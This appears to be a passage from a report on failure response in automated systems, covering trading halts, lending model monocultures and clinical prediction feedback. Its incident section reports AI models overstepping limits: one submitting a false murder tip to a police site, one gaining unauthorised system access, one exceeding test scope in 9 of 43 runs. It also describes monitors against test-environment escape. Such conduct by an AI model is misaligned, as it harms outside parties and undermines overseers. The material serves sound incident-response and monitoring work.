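Knight could have detected the problem before any of this happened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

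When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not show the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then searched for the cause while the system kept trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm lost most of its time deciding what to do, so better detection after the opening would have helped little.

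The response was faster in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the US Senate that the Dow Jones share index was down about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. and then lost another 573 points, or 5.49%, in five minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange operator CME Group, said that during those minutes the price in one of its futures markets fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Software then paused the market for five seconds, a decision nobody could have made in half a second.

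CME Group reported that the futures stopped falling at the pause and then recovered, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The company was describing its own safeguard, and one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Both cases involved simple trading programs, not language-model agents. Language-model agents usually take longer per step, but an operator can run thousands of them at once.

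### A false tip to the police

Slow detection can also delay a response. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. It submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

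The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives 28 September as the day Anthropic found the tip in its logs. If that date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police.

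Another of Anthropic's incidents took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the ones from this incident. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

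### Choosing a response

Operators can respond to an alarm in several ways. The fastest need no human decision.

| Response | How soon it takes effect | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the rate or value of actions | At once | Legitimate work above the cap has to wait |
| Automatic halt | Within seconds | All work stops until the halt ends |
| Pausing one agent | Minutes, if a person decides | Its cases pile up, and other agents wait for it |
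| Stopping an agent and those it started | Minutes, if the operator knows which they are | Many tasks remain half finished |
| Returning to a saved state | Minutes to hours | Good work done since the save is lost |
| Manual operation | Hours | Fewer cases, higher staff costs and human errors |

Most alarms are false when harm is rare, so the cost of a false alarm determines how much evidence a response needs. If a share p of alarms is real, each real response prevents harm H and each false one costs C, then responding automatically is worthwhile when

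pH > (1 − p)C

The monitor in the earlier example, which checked 100,000 events a day, raised about 105 false flags for every real one. If a false pause costs $20, automatic pausing pays when a real alarm prevents more than about $2,100 of harm. If a false shutdown costs $20,000, that threshold rises to about $2.1 million. An operator can therefore let weak evidence trigger a short pause but should want much stronger evidence before shutting everything down.

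### Limits that act without a decision

A cap limits the damage while people are still deciding. In the insurer's doubling example, a cap of $2,000 a minute on all payments would hold the loss over 45 minutes to at most about $66,000 instead of $512,000. The rate of loss would reach the cap after about 19 minutes and could not rise further.

The cap has to cover the whole group. Fifty agents with separate limits of $10,000 can spend $500,000 between them. The cap also has to count actions under way, or the agents can commit to more than the limit before the first payment clears. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups, but the SEC found that these limits did not count outstanding orders and that no firm-wide limit could automatically stop new orders.

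Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to an automatic stop. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so such a connection could have halted trading almost immediately. Another part of the firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

A false stop is most likely on an unusually busy day, when customers may need the service most. Suppose an insurer normally pays out $300,000 a day and sets a cap of $500,000. After a storm, valid payments reach $800,000, and the remaining $300,000 has to wait until someone raises the cap. The insurer should decide in advance who can do that at night.

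An automatic halt can be triggered by the type of action as well as by an amount. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts by a model to escape its test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending a task is more disruptive than the futures market's five-second pause, since a false alarm near the end of a long task can waste hours of work.

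### Pausing and stopping agents

Pausing an agent keeps its memory and unfinished work, so staff can let it continue if they find nothing wrong. Choosing the right agent to pause is difficult. Automatic diagnosis often identifies the wrong one, and some patterns are not caused by any single agent, as with the 50 purchasing agents that each ordered slightly too much.

Staff can also pause a type of work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents. Staff then don't need to identify every risky agent, but a false alarm delays all work of that type.

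An agent that has started others may leave them running when it stops. Suppose a purchasing agent starts five agents to negotiate with suppliers. If staff stop only the purchasing agent, the other five may still place orders, with no agent left to compare those orders. The software needs a record of which agent started which. It should first block the whole group from starting new agents and withdraw the group's permission to spend, then stop each member. Otherwise, one agent could start a replacement while the software is stopping another.

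Stopping the group doesn't cancel emails already sent or jobs scheduled for the next morning, so staff have to look for those separately. A company also can't stop another company's agent that is already acting on its request. It can only withdraw the request and hope the other company responds.

### Returning to a saved state

Restoring an earlier copy of the agents' files and memory can remove a false entry that keeps misleading them. The copy has to predate the error, so the later the error is detected, the more correct entries are lost. If a false entry has been in a shared file for 72 days, restoring a clean copy also erases the correct entries added since. Removing only the false entry loses less, but agents may have copied it elsewhere.

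The operator also has to restore connected agents to the same point in time. If the payment agent is restored to its Monday state while the bank's records include Tuesday's payments, it may pay Tuesday's claims again. Software can block duplicate payments by checking a separate log that the restore doesn't change.

Knight's staff made the failure worse when they tried to go back to earlier software. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then activated the old code that was still on those servers too. An earlier version is only safe to restore if it works with current inputs, and an operator should test that before an emergency.

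### How a stop affects the other agents

Stopping one agent changes the conditions for all the others. Suppose three agents each handle 100 cases an hour and can manage at most 140. If an alarm stops one, the other two receive 150 each and fall behind. Their slow replies may then set off an alarm that stops a second agent, leaving the last one with all 300 cases an hour.

Other agents may also misinterpret a missing reply. A purchasing agent that gets no figure from a stopped stock agent might treat the stock as zero and order more. An agent that repeats an unanswered request every minute will send it 120 times during a two-hour pause.

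The software should therefore clearly mark a stopped agent as unavailable and hold its cases or send them to people. When the agent restarts, it should take on work gradually. Operators can rehearse this in a simulation or shadow environment by stopping each agent in turn and watching what the others do.

### Running without the system

Manual operation requires enough staff who still know how to do the work. Suppose an insurer receives 400 claims a day and its AI agents refer 3% of them, or 12, to staff. If one person can handle 20 claims a day, handling all 400 manually takes 20 people. With only four people, the insurer can handle 80, and the backlog grows by 320 a day. It has to decide in advance which claims to handle first.

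Staff need practice because their everyday work no longer covers the whole job. Someone who handles only the difficult 3% of claims may not know how to open an ordinary one, or may find that only the agents' account has access to the records. A half-day exercise without the agents would reveal such problems and let the insurer measure how long staff take to decide whether to stop the agents, the stage that cost Knight so much. The exercise causes some delay and overtime, but staff who have never worked without the agents will be reluctant to turn them off.

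### Preventing what cannot be undone

When a single action is irreversible, any response after it comes too late. The false police tip was complete as soon as the model submitted the form. Quicker detection would have let Anthropic warn the police sooner, but it would not have stopped the submission. In such cases, monitoring cannot replace testing, narrow permissions and checks before the action.

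An operator can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If an insurer needs 45 minutes to respond to an alarm, holding every payment for an hour gives it time to cancel a bad one, provided the alarm comes within the first 15 minutes. Every customer then waits an extra hour. When an action can't wait, as in fast trading, the operator has to rely on limits already in the software.

Removing access is even more reliable. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic cut web access in all its internal tests after the police tip and other cases. However, tests without the live web are less realistic.

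The argument against monitoring therefore holds for fast, irreversible harm, but is much weaker where damage builds slowly or people can reverse it. An operator who catches a loop of rejected claims after a day can still reopen the claims.

### Turning incidents into tests

An incident shows testers a failure they may not have imagined. They can replay the incident against each new version, but they should also test for the wider weakness that led to it.

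Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added the test data to a list of things to check. It did not consider more broadly whether it could stop wrong orders from any of its systems. It could have tested this by feeding wrong orders into each system in turn and checking whether anything blocked them before they reached the market.

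Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's recent cases into four types, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data. Testers can build mock websites for each type. For a multi-agent system, they should add test cases in which an agent that isn't allowed to submit a form asks another agent to do it.

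### What incident reports leave out

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides both for tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. Testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

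Public databases are less useful for estimating failure rates. One entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers laboratory findings that caused no real-world harm, and its summary is marked as AI-generated. Such entries can suggest new tests, but counting them would not show how often agents fail in use.

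Much also depends on what companies publish. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable but makes the cases harder for others to reproduce. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a White House task force has told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Faster disclosure would help, but a prompt report can still lack the facts that testers need.

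For multi-agent systems, the most valuable missing data are the messages between agents before a failure, the time each stage of the response took, and the near misses in which a limit prevented a failure. Operators also need records of false halts, which are rarely counted as incidents because nothing went wrong. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a limit that prevented one large loss also blocked thousands of valid cases.

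## Credit

Lenders have used statistical models to judge borrowers for decades, and some are now adding agents built on language models. Mistakes can stay hidden for a long time, because a bad loan can take months to fail and a lender may never find out that it refused someone who would have repaid.

### How an application passes through several systems

At a highly automated lender, one application could pass through five systems.

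| Step | What the system does | How it affects other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects documents and extracts income and debts | A misread income affects every later calculation |
| Fraud | Looks for false identities and forged documents | Applicants it rejects never reach scoring |
| Scoring | Estimates the chance that the applicant will default | Determines who gets a loan |
| Pricing | Sets the interest rate and the credit limit | A higher rate makes the loan harder to repay |
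| Collections | Contacts borrowers who fall behind and agrees new payment dates | Changes the repayment records that train the next scoring model |

A system that requests a payslip, reads it and then requests another is an agent, unlike a scoring model that only returns a number.

These systems can affect one another in ways that nobody planned. Suppose a collections agent becomes good at helping self-employed borrowers catch up on missed payments. The records then show that self-employed people repay, so the retrained scoring model approves more of them. The collections agent now has more cases than it can handle, so it contacts borrowers later and defaults rise. A test of the scoring model on past records would have found it accurate.

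Scoring models are in everyday use, but there is little evidence on agents. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) covers a May report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. The OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, which suggests that such use was still limited. By November, the OCC (2026) listed credit decisions among the activities where its examiners might need to evaluate AI. Barclays' probe for risky agent actions, described earlier, was a research set-up. It is hard to say how many loans agents decide, but US regulators have promised to ask banks about their use of AI.

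### When every lender refuses the same person

Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share of applicants refused by all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the share is 20%. Among 100,000 people who apply to all five, that is the difference between 32 people and 20,000. Each lender refuses 20% either way, so none of them can detect the difference in its own records.

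Real lenders fall between these extremes. Separate models often use the same credit file, and some applicants would struggle to repay any lender. Suppose 10% of applicants have weak files. Each lender refuses 65% of them and 15% of everyone else, and the lenders decide independently within each group. Each still refuses 20% overall, but the share refused by all five is

0.1 × 0.65⁵ + 0.9 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 1.2%

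That is about 36 times the figure for independent lenders, even though the lenders share no model. Comparing the 20% with 1.2% rather than 0.03% is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of sharing a model.

Uniform refusals from a shared model are not emergent in the sense used here, because each lender would refuse the same person even if the others did not exist. They can become emergent when one lender's decision affects the next. For example, an application may be recorded on the applicant's credit file and lower their score with other lenders, so someone who is refused and keeps applying becomes less likely to be accepted.

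Sharing a model can make the whole market worse even if the model is more accurate than the ones it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm. Suppose five lenders use separate models, each of which wrongly refuses 15% of good borrowers, independently of the others. Fewer than one good borrower in 10,000 is refused by all five. If the lenders instead share a model that wrongly refuses only 10%, then 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan from any of them.

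But separate models have a disadvantage for lenders. If each model wrongly approves 10% of the people who will default, 41% of those people can get a loan from at least one of the five lenders. If the lenders share one model with the same error rate, only 10% can.

### Research on shared models

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring uniform outcomes by dividing the share of people who get a bad outcome from every system by the share expected if the systems were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. In the example above, the ratio is 36 for the five lenders with separate models and 625 for the five with a shared model.

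Researchers tested the effect of shared training data on 1,000 German credit records. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether it was larger than 2,000 marks. When both models learned from the same records, their mistakes fell on the same people more often than when each learned from its own sample. The error rates were almost identical in both cases, so checking accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect did not appear in every test they ran on other data.

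Results are mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on images, systems that shared a foundation model had less uniform errors than systems trained from scratch. Lenders that adapt the same language model therefore won't necessarily refuse the same people, and someone has to measure whether they do.

Using different language models only partly reduces shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the correlation between forecasting agents' errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 were equivalent to about 2.2. These figures come from forecasting questions, so the figures for loan decisions could be quite different.

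The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million applicants whom one vendor's models had screened for 156 employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

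The vendor based its scores on games that applicants played, and reused the results for up to 330 days. This resembles several lenders reading the same credit file. But in the simulation, 52 of the 495 models recommended even the least successful applicant. Credit also differs from hiring in that it is sometimes correct for every lender to refuse an applicant, because a person who can't afford a loan from one lender may not be able to afford it from another.

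*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the claim that a shared algorithm raises the risk of people being excluded everywhere. In the earlier example, separate models that used similar data still left some applicants with no lender, but only 1.2%, compared with 20% under a fully shared model. The size of the gap in real lending is still an open question.

### Why wrongful refusals persist

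A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so it trains its next scoring model on approved applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that these applicants differ from applicants as a whole. This creates a feedback loop, because the old model's decisions determine which applicants are in the new model's training data.

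Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 10%. Its model estimates a 12% risk for recent immigrants, but only 6% would default. The lender refuses them all, never sees them repay, and so has no evidence to correct the estimate. The opposite mistake tends to get corrected. If the model estimated 6% and the true figure were 12%, the lender would approve them, lose money and discover the error.

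Shared models make a wrongful refusal harder to discover. If five lenders have separate models, and each has an independent 30% chance of putting the group below the cut-off, the chance that at least one lends to them is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

With one shared model, it is 30%. Once a lender has approved some of these applicants, other lenders can learn from the repayment records that a credit bureau collects. If every lender refuses the group, there are no repayments to learn from.

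Lenders use several methods, known as reject inference, to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) discusses the first three below, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) develops a version of the fourth.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Approved applicants who resemble refused ones count for more | It assumes that approved and refused people with the same recorded details are equally risky |
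| Heckman's two-stage model | Statisticians model approval and repayment together, to allow for hidden factors that affect both | The result depends on assumptions about those factors |
| Credit bureau records | The lender checks how refused applicants repaid other lenders | Records may be unavailable, and there are none for people whom every lender refused |
| Labels from a model | A model guesses which refused applicants would have defaulted | It can repeat the original mistake |

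To guard against repeating the mistake, *Fighting Sampling Bias* labels only the refused applicants with the most extreme scores, and uses a different kind of algorithm for this than the one used for lending. It favours logistic regression, which, unlike models built from decision trees, can extend a trend beyond the range of approved applicants. But the trend may not hold for the people the lender refused.

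The direct solution is to lend to a small random sample of people the model would refuse. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applicants a month and gives 100 of them loans of $2,000. If 20 default and the lender loses $1,500 on each, the experiment costs $30,000 a month, less the interest from the other 80. One month's loans give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29% for the default rate among refused applicants. A year's loans narrow the range to about 18% to 22%, if the rate stays at 20%. The lender should keep these loans small, because a default also harms the borrower.

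### Testing a challenger model

Lenders call the model in use the "champion" and a possible replacement the "challenger". In shadow mode, the challenger scores each new application while the champion makes the decision.

Suppose each model would approve 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and both would approve the same 7,500. Only the champion approves another 500, and only the challenger would approve a different 500. A year later, the lender finds that 12% of the first 500 defaulted. It does not know how many of the second 500 would have defaulted, because none of them got a loan. With equal loans and prices, the challenger is better only if the second group's default rate would have been below 12%. The lender can estimate that rate by approving a random 100 of the second group.

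Replaying past applications is faster, because the lender already knows how the approved loans turned out. But this method, too, lacks outcomes for refused applicants. Scoring the challenger only on old loans tests it only on people the old model judged safe. The outcomes also reflect the interest rates charged at the time. A borrower who defaulted at 25% might have repaid at 15%, so the records can't fully show what would happen if a new pricing agent offered lower rates.

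A challenger that uses a language model should be tested on its reasons as well as its decisions, since US lenders have to tell refused applicants why. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real mortgage applications to small open models and compared their reasons for refusal with those of the actual lenders. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons two lists share divided by the number of distinct reasons across them. If a lender cites debt and credit history, and a model cites credit history, employment and collateral, they share one of four reasons, so the similarity is 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.40.

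The audit also changed the neighbourhood in each application. When the neighbourhood changed from mostly white to minority, most of the reasons the models added were ones the lender had not cited. The resulting differences in similarity were small, about 0.01 to 0.02 for three of the four models, and larger models might behave differently. Still, a lender that compared only approvals and refusals could have missed the change in reasons.

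### Simulating a lending market

Real lending records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the designer of a simulated market can decide this for each applicant. The designer can run the simulation with five lenders using separate models, then with all five sharing one model, and count the applicants in each run who would have repaid but whom every lender refused. The simulation should let refused applicants apply to other lenders, and it should retrain each model on the loans that model approves, so that both can affect later decisions.

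The result depends on the default rate among refused applicants, which the lender doesn't know and has to assume. Running the simulated market with default rates from 5% to 30% would show whether the conclusion holds across that range. A random sample of real refused applicants can then narrow the range. If the simulation includes pricing agents, it should also measure whether they keep interest rates high, as some pairs of agents did with prices in the experiments described earlier.

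### Monitoring with the population stability index

Many lenders check whether their applicants are changing with the population stability index. They sort applicants into groups, usually by score, and compare the actual share in each group, a, with the expected share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose a lender expects 25% of its applicants in the high-risk group, 50% in the middle group and 25% in the low-risk group. This month the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%.

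| Group | Expected | Actual | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln 1.4 ≈ 0.034 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005 |
| Low risk | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.011 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

The index is 0.05, well under the usual warning line of 0.1, although the high-risk group has grown by 40%. If the lender approved everyone and the groups defaulted at rates of 12%, 4% and 1%, the overall default rate would rise by 18%, from 5.25% to 6.2%, without triggering a warning.

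The index has other limits too:

- It ignores direction. If the low-risk group had grown to 35% and the high-risk group had shrunk to 20%, the index would also be 0.05.
- It doesn't measure repayment. If the shares stay the same but people in every group lose their jobs, the index is zero.
- It is unreliable for small samples. With ten equal groups and 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average of about 0.09.

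A lender should therefore chart the share in each group as well as the index. It should also calculate both for approved borrowers, since a change in the model can alter who gets a loan even if the applicants stay the same.

None of these measures can show uniform refusals, because detecting them requires matching the same person across lenders. A credit bureau, a regulator or a vendor that scores applicants for several lenders may be able to do this. The hiring study was possible because the vendor had given each applicant a single identifier.

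### Early signs of bad loans

Lenders often count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late. By that definition, a loan made on 1 January, with its first payment due on 1 February, can't default before May, and many bad loans take much longer. If the model that approved the loan is faulty, the lender may use it to make thousands more loans in the meantime.

Missed first payments give an earlier warning. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 borrowers normally miss their first payment. If 35 of January's 1,000 borrowers miss theirs, that is about 3.4 standard deviations above normal, and the lender knows in February. The lender should compare loans by the month it made them. Otherwise a rapid increase in new loans, few of which have had time to default, can make the whole portfolio look healthier than it is.

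Another early sign is the share of decisions that staff overturn. If it rises from 4% to 9% in a week, the agents may be handling a new kind of application badly. A fall is harder to interpret, because overworked staff may have stopped checking.

A collections agent can distort these signals. If it starts to offer payment holidays more freely, fewer payments count as late, even though borrowers are no better able to repay. The lender should count loans with changed terms separately, and tell the team that runs the scoring model whenever the collections agent changes.

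### Rules in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. The new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises, covers testing, validation and monitoring. It is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

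The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software. In the chain of five systems, it therefore probably covers a statistical scoring model, but it does not cover a language-model agent that collects documents or negotiates repayments. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that banks still have to manage the risks of such agents under their general controls.

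According to Orrick, the new text also drops detailed discussions of early warning measures, analysis of overturned decisions, and comparisons with other models. Lenders can still use these methods, and the risks they address remain.

The regulators promised to ask banks for information on their use of AI, including agents. Such a request would not create new rules (The Daily Record, 2026), but it would help regulators decide whether to act. The request does not appear in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which run to 2 December, or its *2026 news releases* (2026), which run to 4 December.

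In the meantime, examiners have received advice. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions and risk levels for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The OCC issued its own framework on 4 November (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary systems, though it applies mainly to generative and agentic ones.

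Under the OCC's framework, risk depends on what a system can do and what happens if it fails, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, and that plans for handling failures may cover outside agents that contact the bank. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, and an examiner who looks at one bank at a time can't tell whether the applicants that bank refused were refused everywhere else.

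### Rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which financial firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. It took its first firms in late 2025. Live tests can show how customers respond, but if each firm tests separately, they won't show whether several lenders refuse the same people.

The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, a duty called post-market monitoring. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems. A provider of a scoring model might therefore have to examine how an AI collections agent affects the repayment data, although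 the Act does not describe such a case.

Under the original Act, these duties would apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders and their vendors should check the current text of the Act for the date in force.

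## Healthcare

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff about patients who may die, develop sepsis or suffer kidney damage. Once staff treat a patient because of a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment, just as lenders cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the hospital later retrains the model or adds a second one, the training data will include patient records changed by the first model's warnings.

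### Models that change one another's data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues studied this effect in a 2023 simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The table gives the losses reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

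| What the hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Each percentage point drop in specificity adds ten false alarms per 1,000 such patients.

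The losses occur because successful treatment removes the outcome the model learned to predict. Suppose 1,000 patients have a warning sign in their blood tests, and 30% of them would die with ordinary care. Another 1,000 lack the sign, and 5% of them would die. The model flags everyone with the sign, staff give them extra care, and deaths in that group fall from 300 to 60. The records now show death rates of 6% with the sign and 5% without it. A model retrained on these records gives the sign little weight and stops flagging those patients. If staff then stop the extra care, up to 240 more people die. This is performative prediction, as with the traffic forecasts described earlier, but here the hospital wants to prevent the predicted outcome.

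When clinicians act on a model that predicts kidney injury, they can distort the data used to train a second model that predicts death. Preventing the injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the second model learns too weak a link between early kidney trouble and death. When both models run at once, acting on one prediction makes the other out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that each prediction would then need freshly gathered data, which can be costly or impractical.

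The loss of accuracy when two models run at once fits the description of emergent behaviour, although the models are not agents, because each only returns a number and staff decide what to do. The loss arises from the two models together, nobody specified it, and it disappears when only one is in use. A hospital that tested each model separately could approve both and still find that each is less accurate when they run together.

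The figures come from a simulation. In a real hospital, the loss would depend on how often staff act on the warnings and how well the treatment works. Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Trained on records from 2016 and 2017, the model had an average AUROC of 0.875 out of 1 over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. Retraining probably helped in this case because the predictions did not change who was admitted.

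### Telling success from failure

Later work has shown that the same loop can mislead the people who monitor a model. In the example above, 30% of the flagged patients would have died without extra care. With treatment, 6% die, so a dashboard would show that 94% of the warnings were false. The model is as good as before, but its apparent failure could lead the hospital to retrain it on the altered records. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found this pattern. Monitoring that allowed for the feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

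A hospital can allow for this only if it knows which patients staff treated differently because of a model. Vaid and colleagues recommended recording how and when predictions influence decisions, since most remedies depend on that information. They also advised developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before using it there.

A lender can approve a small random sample of risky applicants to learn how they repay, but withholding a useful warning from random patients is much harder to justify. Hospitals can instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 20% and 19% are nearly alike, but only the first group triggers an alert. If 12% of the first group die and 18% of the second, the alerts probably prevent about a third of deaths near the threshold. This comparison requires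 many patients, and it doesn't measure the effect on people at much higher risk.

Hospitals have little research to guide them on when to retrain AI models. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine does not study the subject systematically and gives too much credit for building new models compared with maintaining old ones.

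### Silent trials

A silent trial is shadow running in a hospital, so the staff treating the patients don't see the model's output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describe it as a way to get local evidence on performance, fairness and safety without affecting care. A silent trial can check:

- **The data.** A model may need a blood result that, in this hospital, arrives six hours too late.
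- **Local accuracy.** The predicted risks should match what happens to this hospital's patients, including smaller groups among them.
- **The number of alerts.** Staff can choose a threshold after seeing how many warnings each one would produce.
- **Unsuitable patients.** *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often the model meets patients it does not support.

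Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model performed markedly worse in its first silent test than in development. The trial's outcome measure was also a problem because it counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. A correct prediction could therefore count as a false alarm if a family declined an operation.

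There is no standard length for a silent trial, and the number of patients with the outcome matters more than the number of weeks. A clinic that sees 20 suitable children a month, two of whom need surgery, would need 25 months to collect 50 surgical cases. If the model catches 45 of the 50, its estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence range of about 78% to 97%. If only five of the 50 children come from a minority group and the model catches all five, its true catch rate for that group could still be as low as 48%. A busy emergency department could collect as many cases in weeks, but a trial that short would miss seasonal changes.

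Recent reviews found that the quality of silent trials varies widely. One by Tikhomirov and colleagues, summarised in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist, though an international group called CANAIRI is writing some. A hospital told that a product "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured and where.

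A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, because they never see it. They might ignore good warnings, or show automation bias by following bad ones against their own correct judgement. In one study in El Arab and colleagues' review, help from a language model improved doctors' average performance in reading brain scans, but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

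Other methods can cover part of this gap. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a test in which 14 doctors used a tool on written cases before its release. The tool predicts aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, and had an AUROC of 0.901, but the doctors still raised concerns about alert fatigue, biased diagnoses and disruption to their work. Only one of the review's 20 studies ran such a simulation, and only two evaluated a tool after release.

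A randomised trial can measure the effect on patients, but *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that it typically takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. Records from a silent trial show what happens to patients when the model has no influence, so a hospital should also keep them as a baseline for later retraining.

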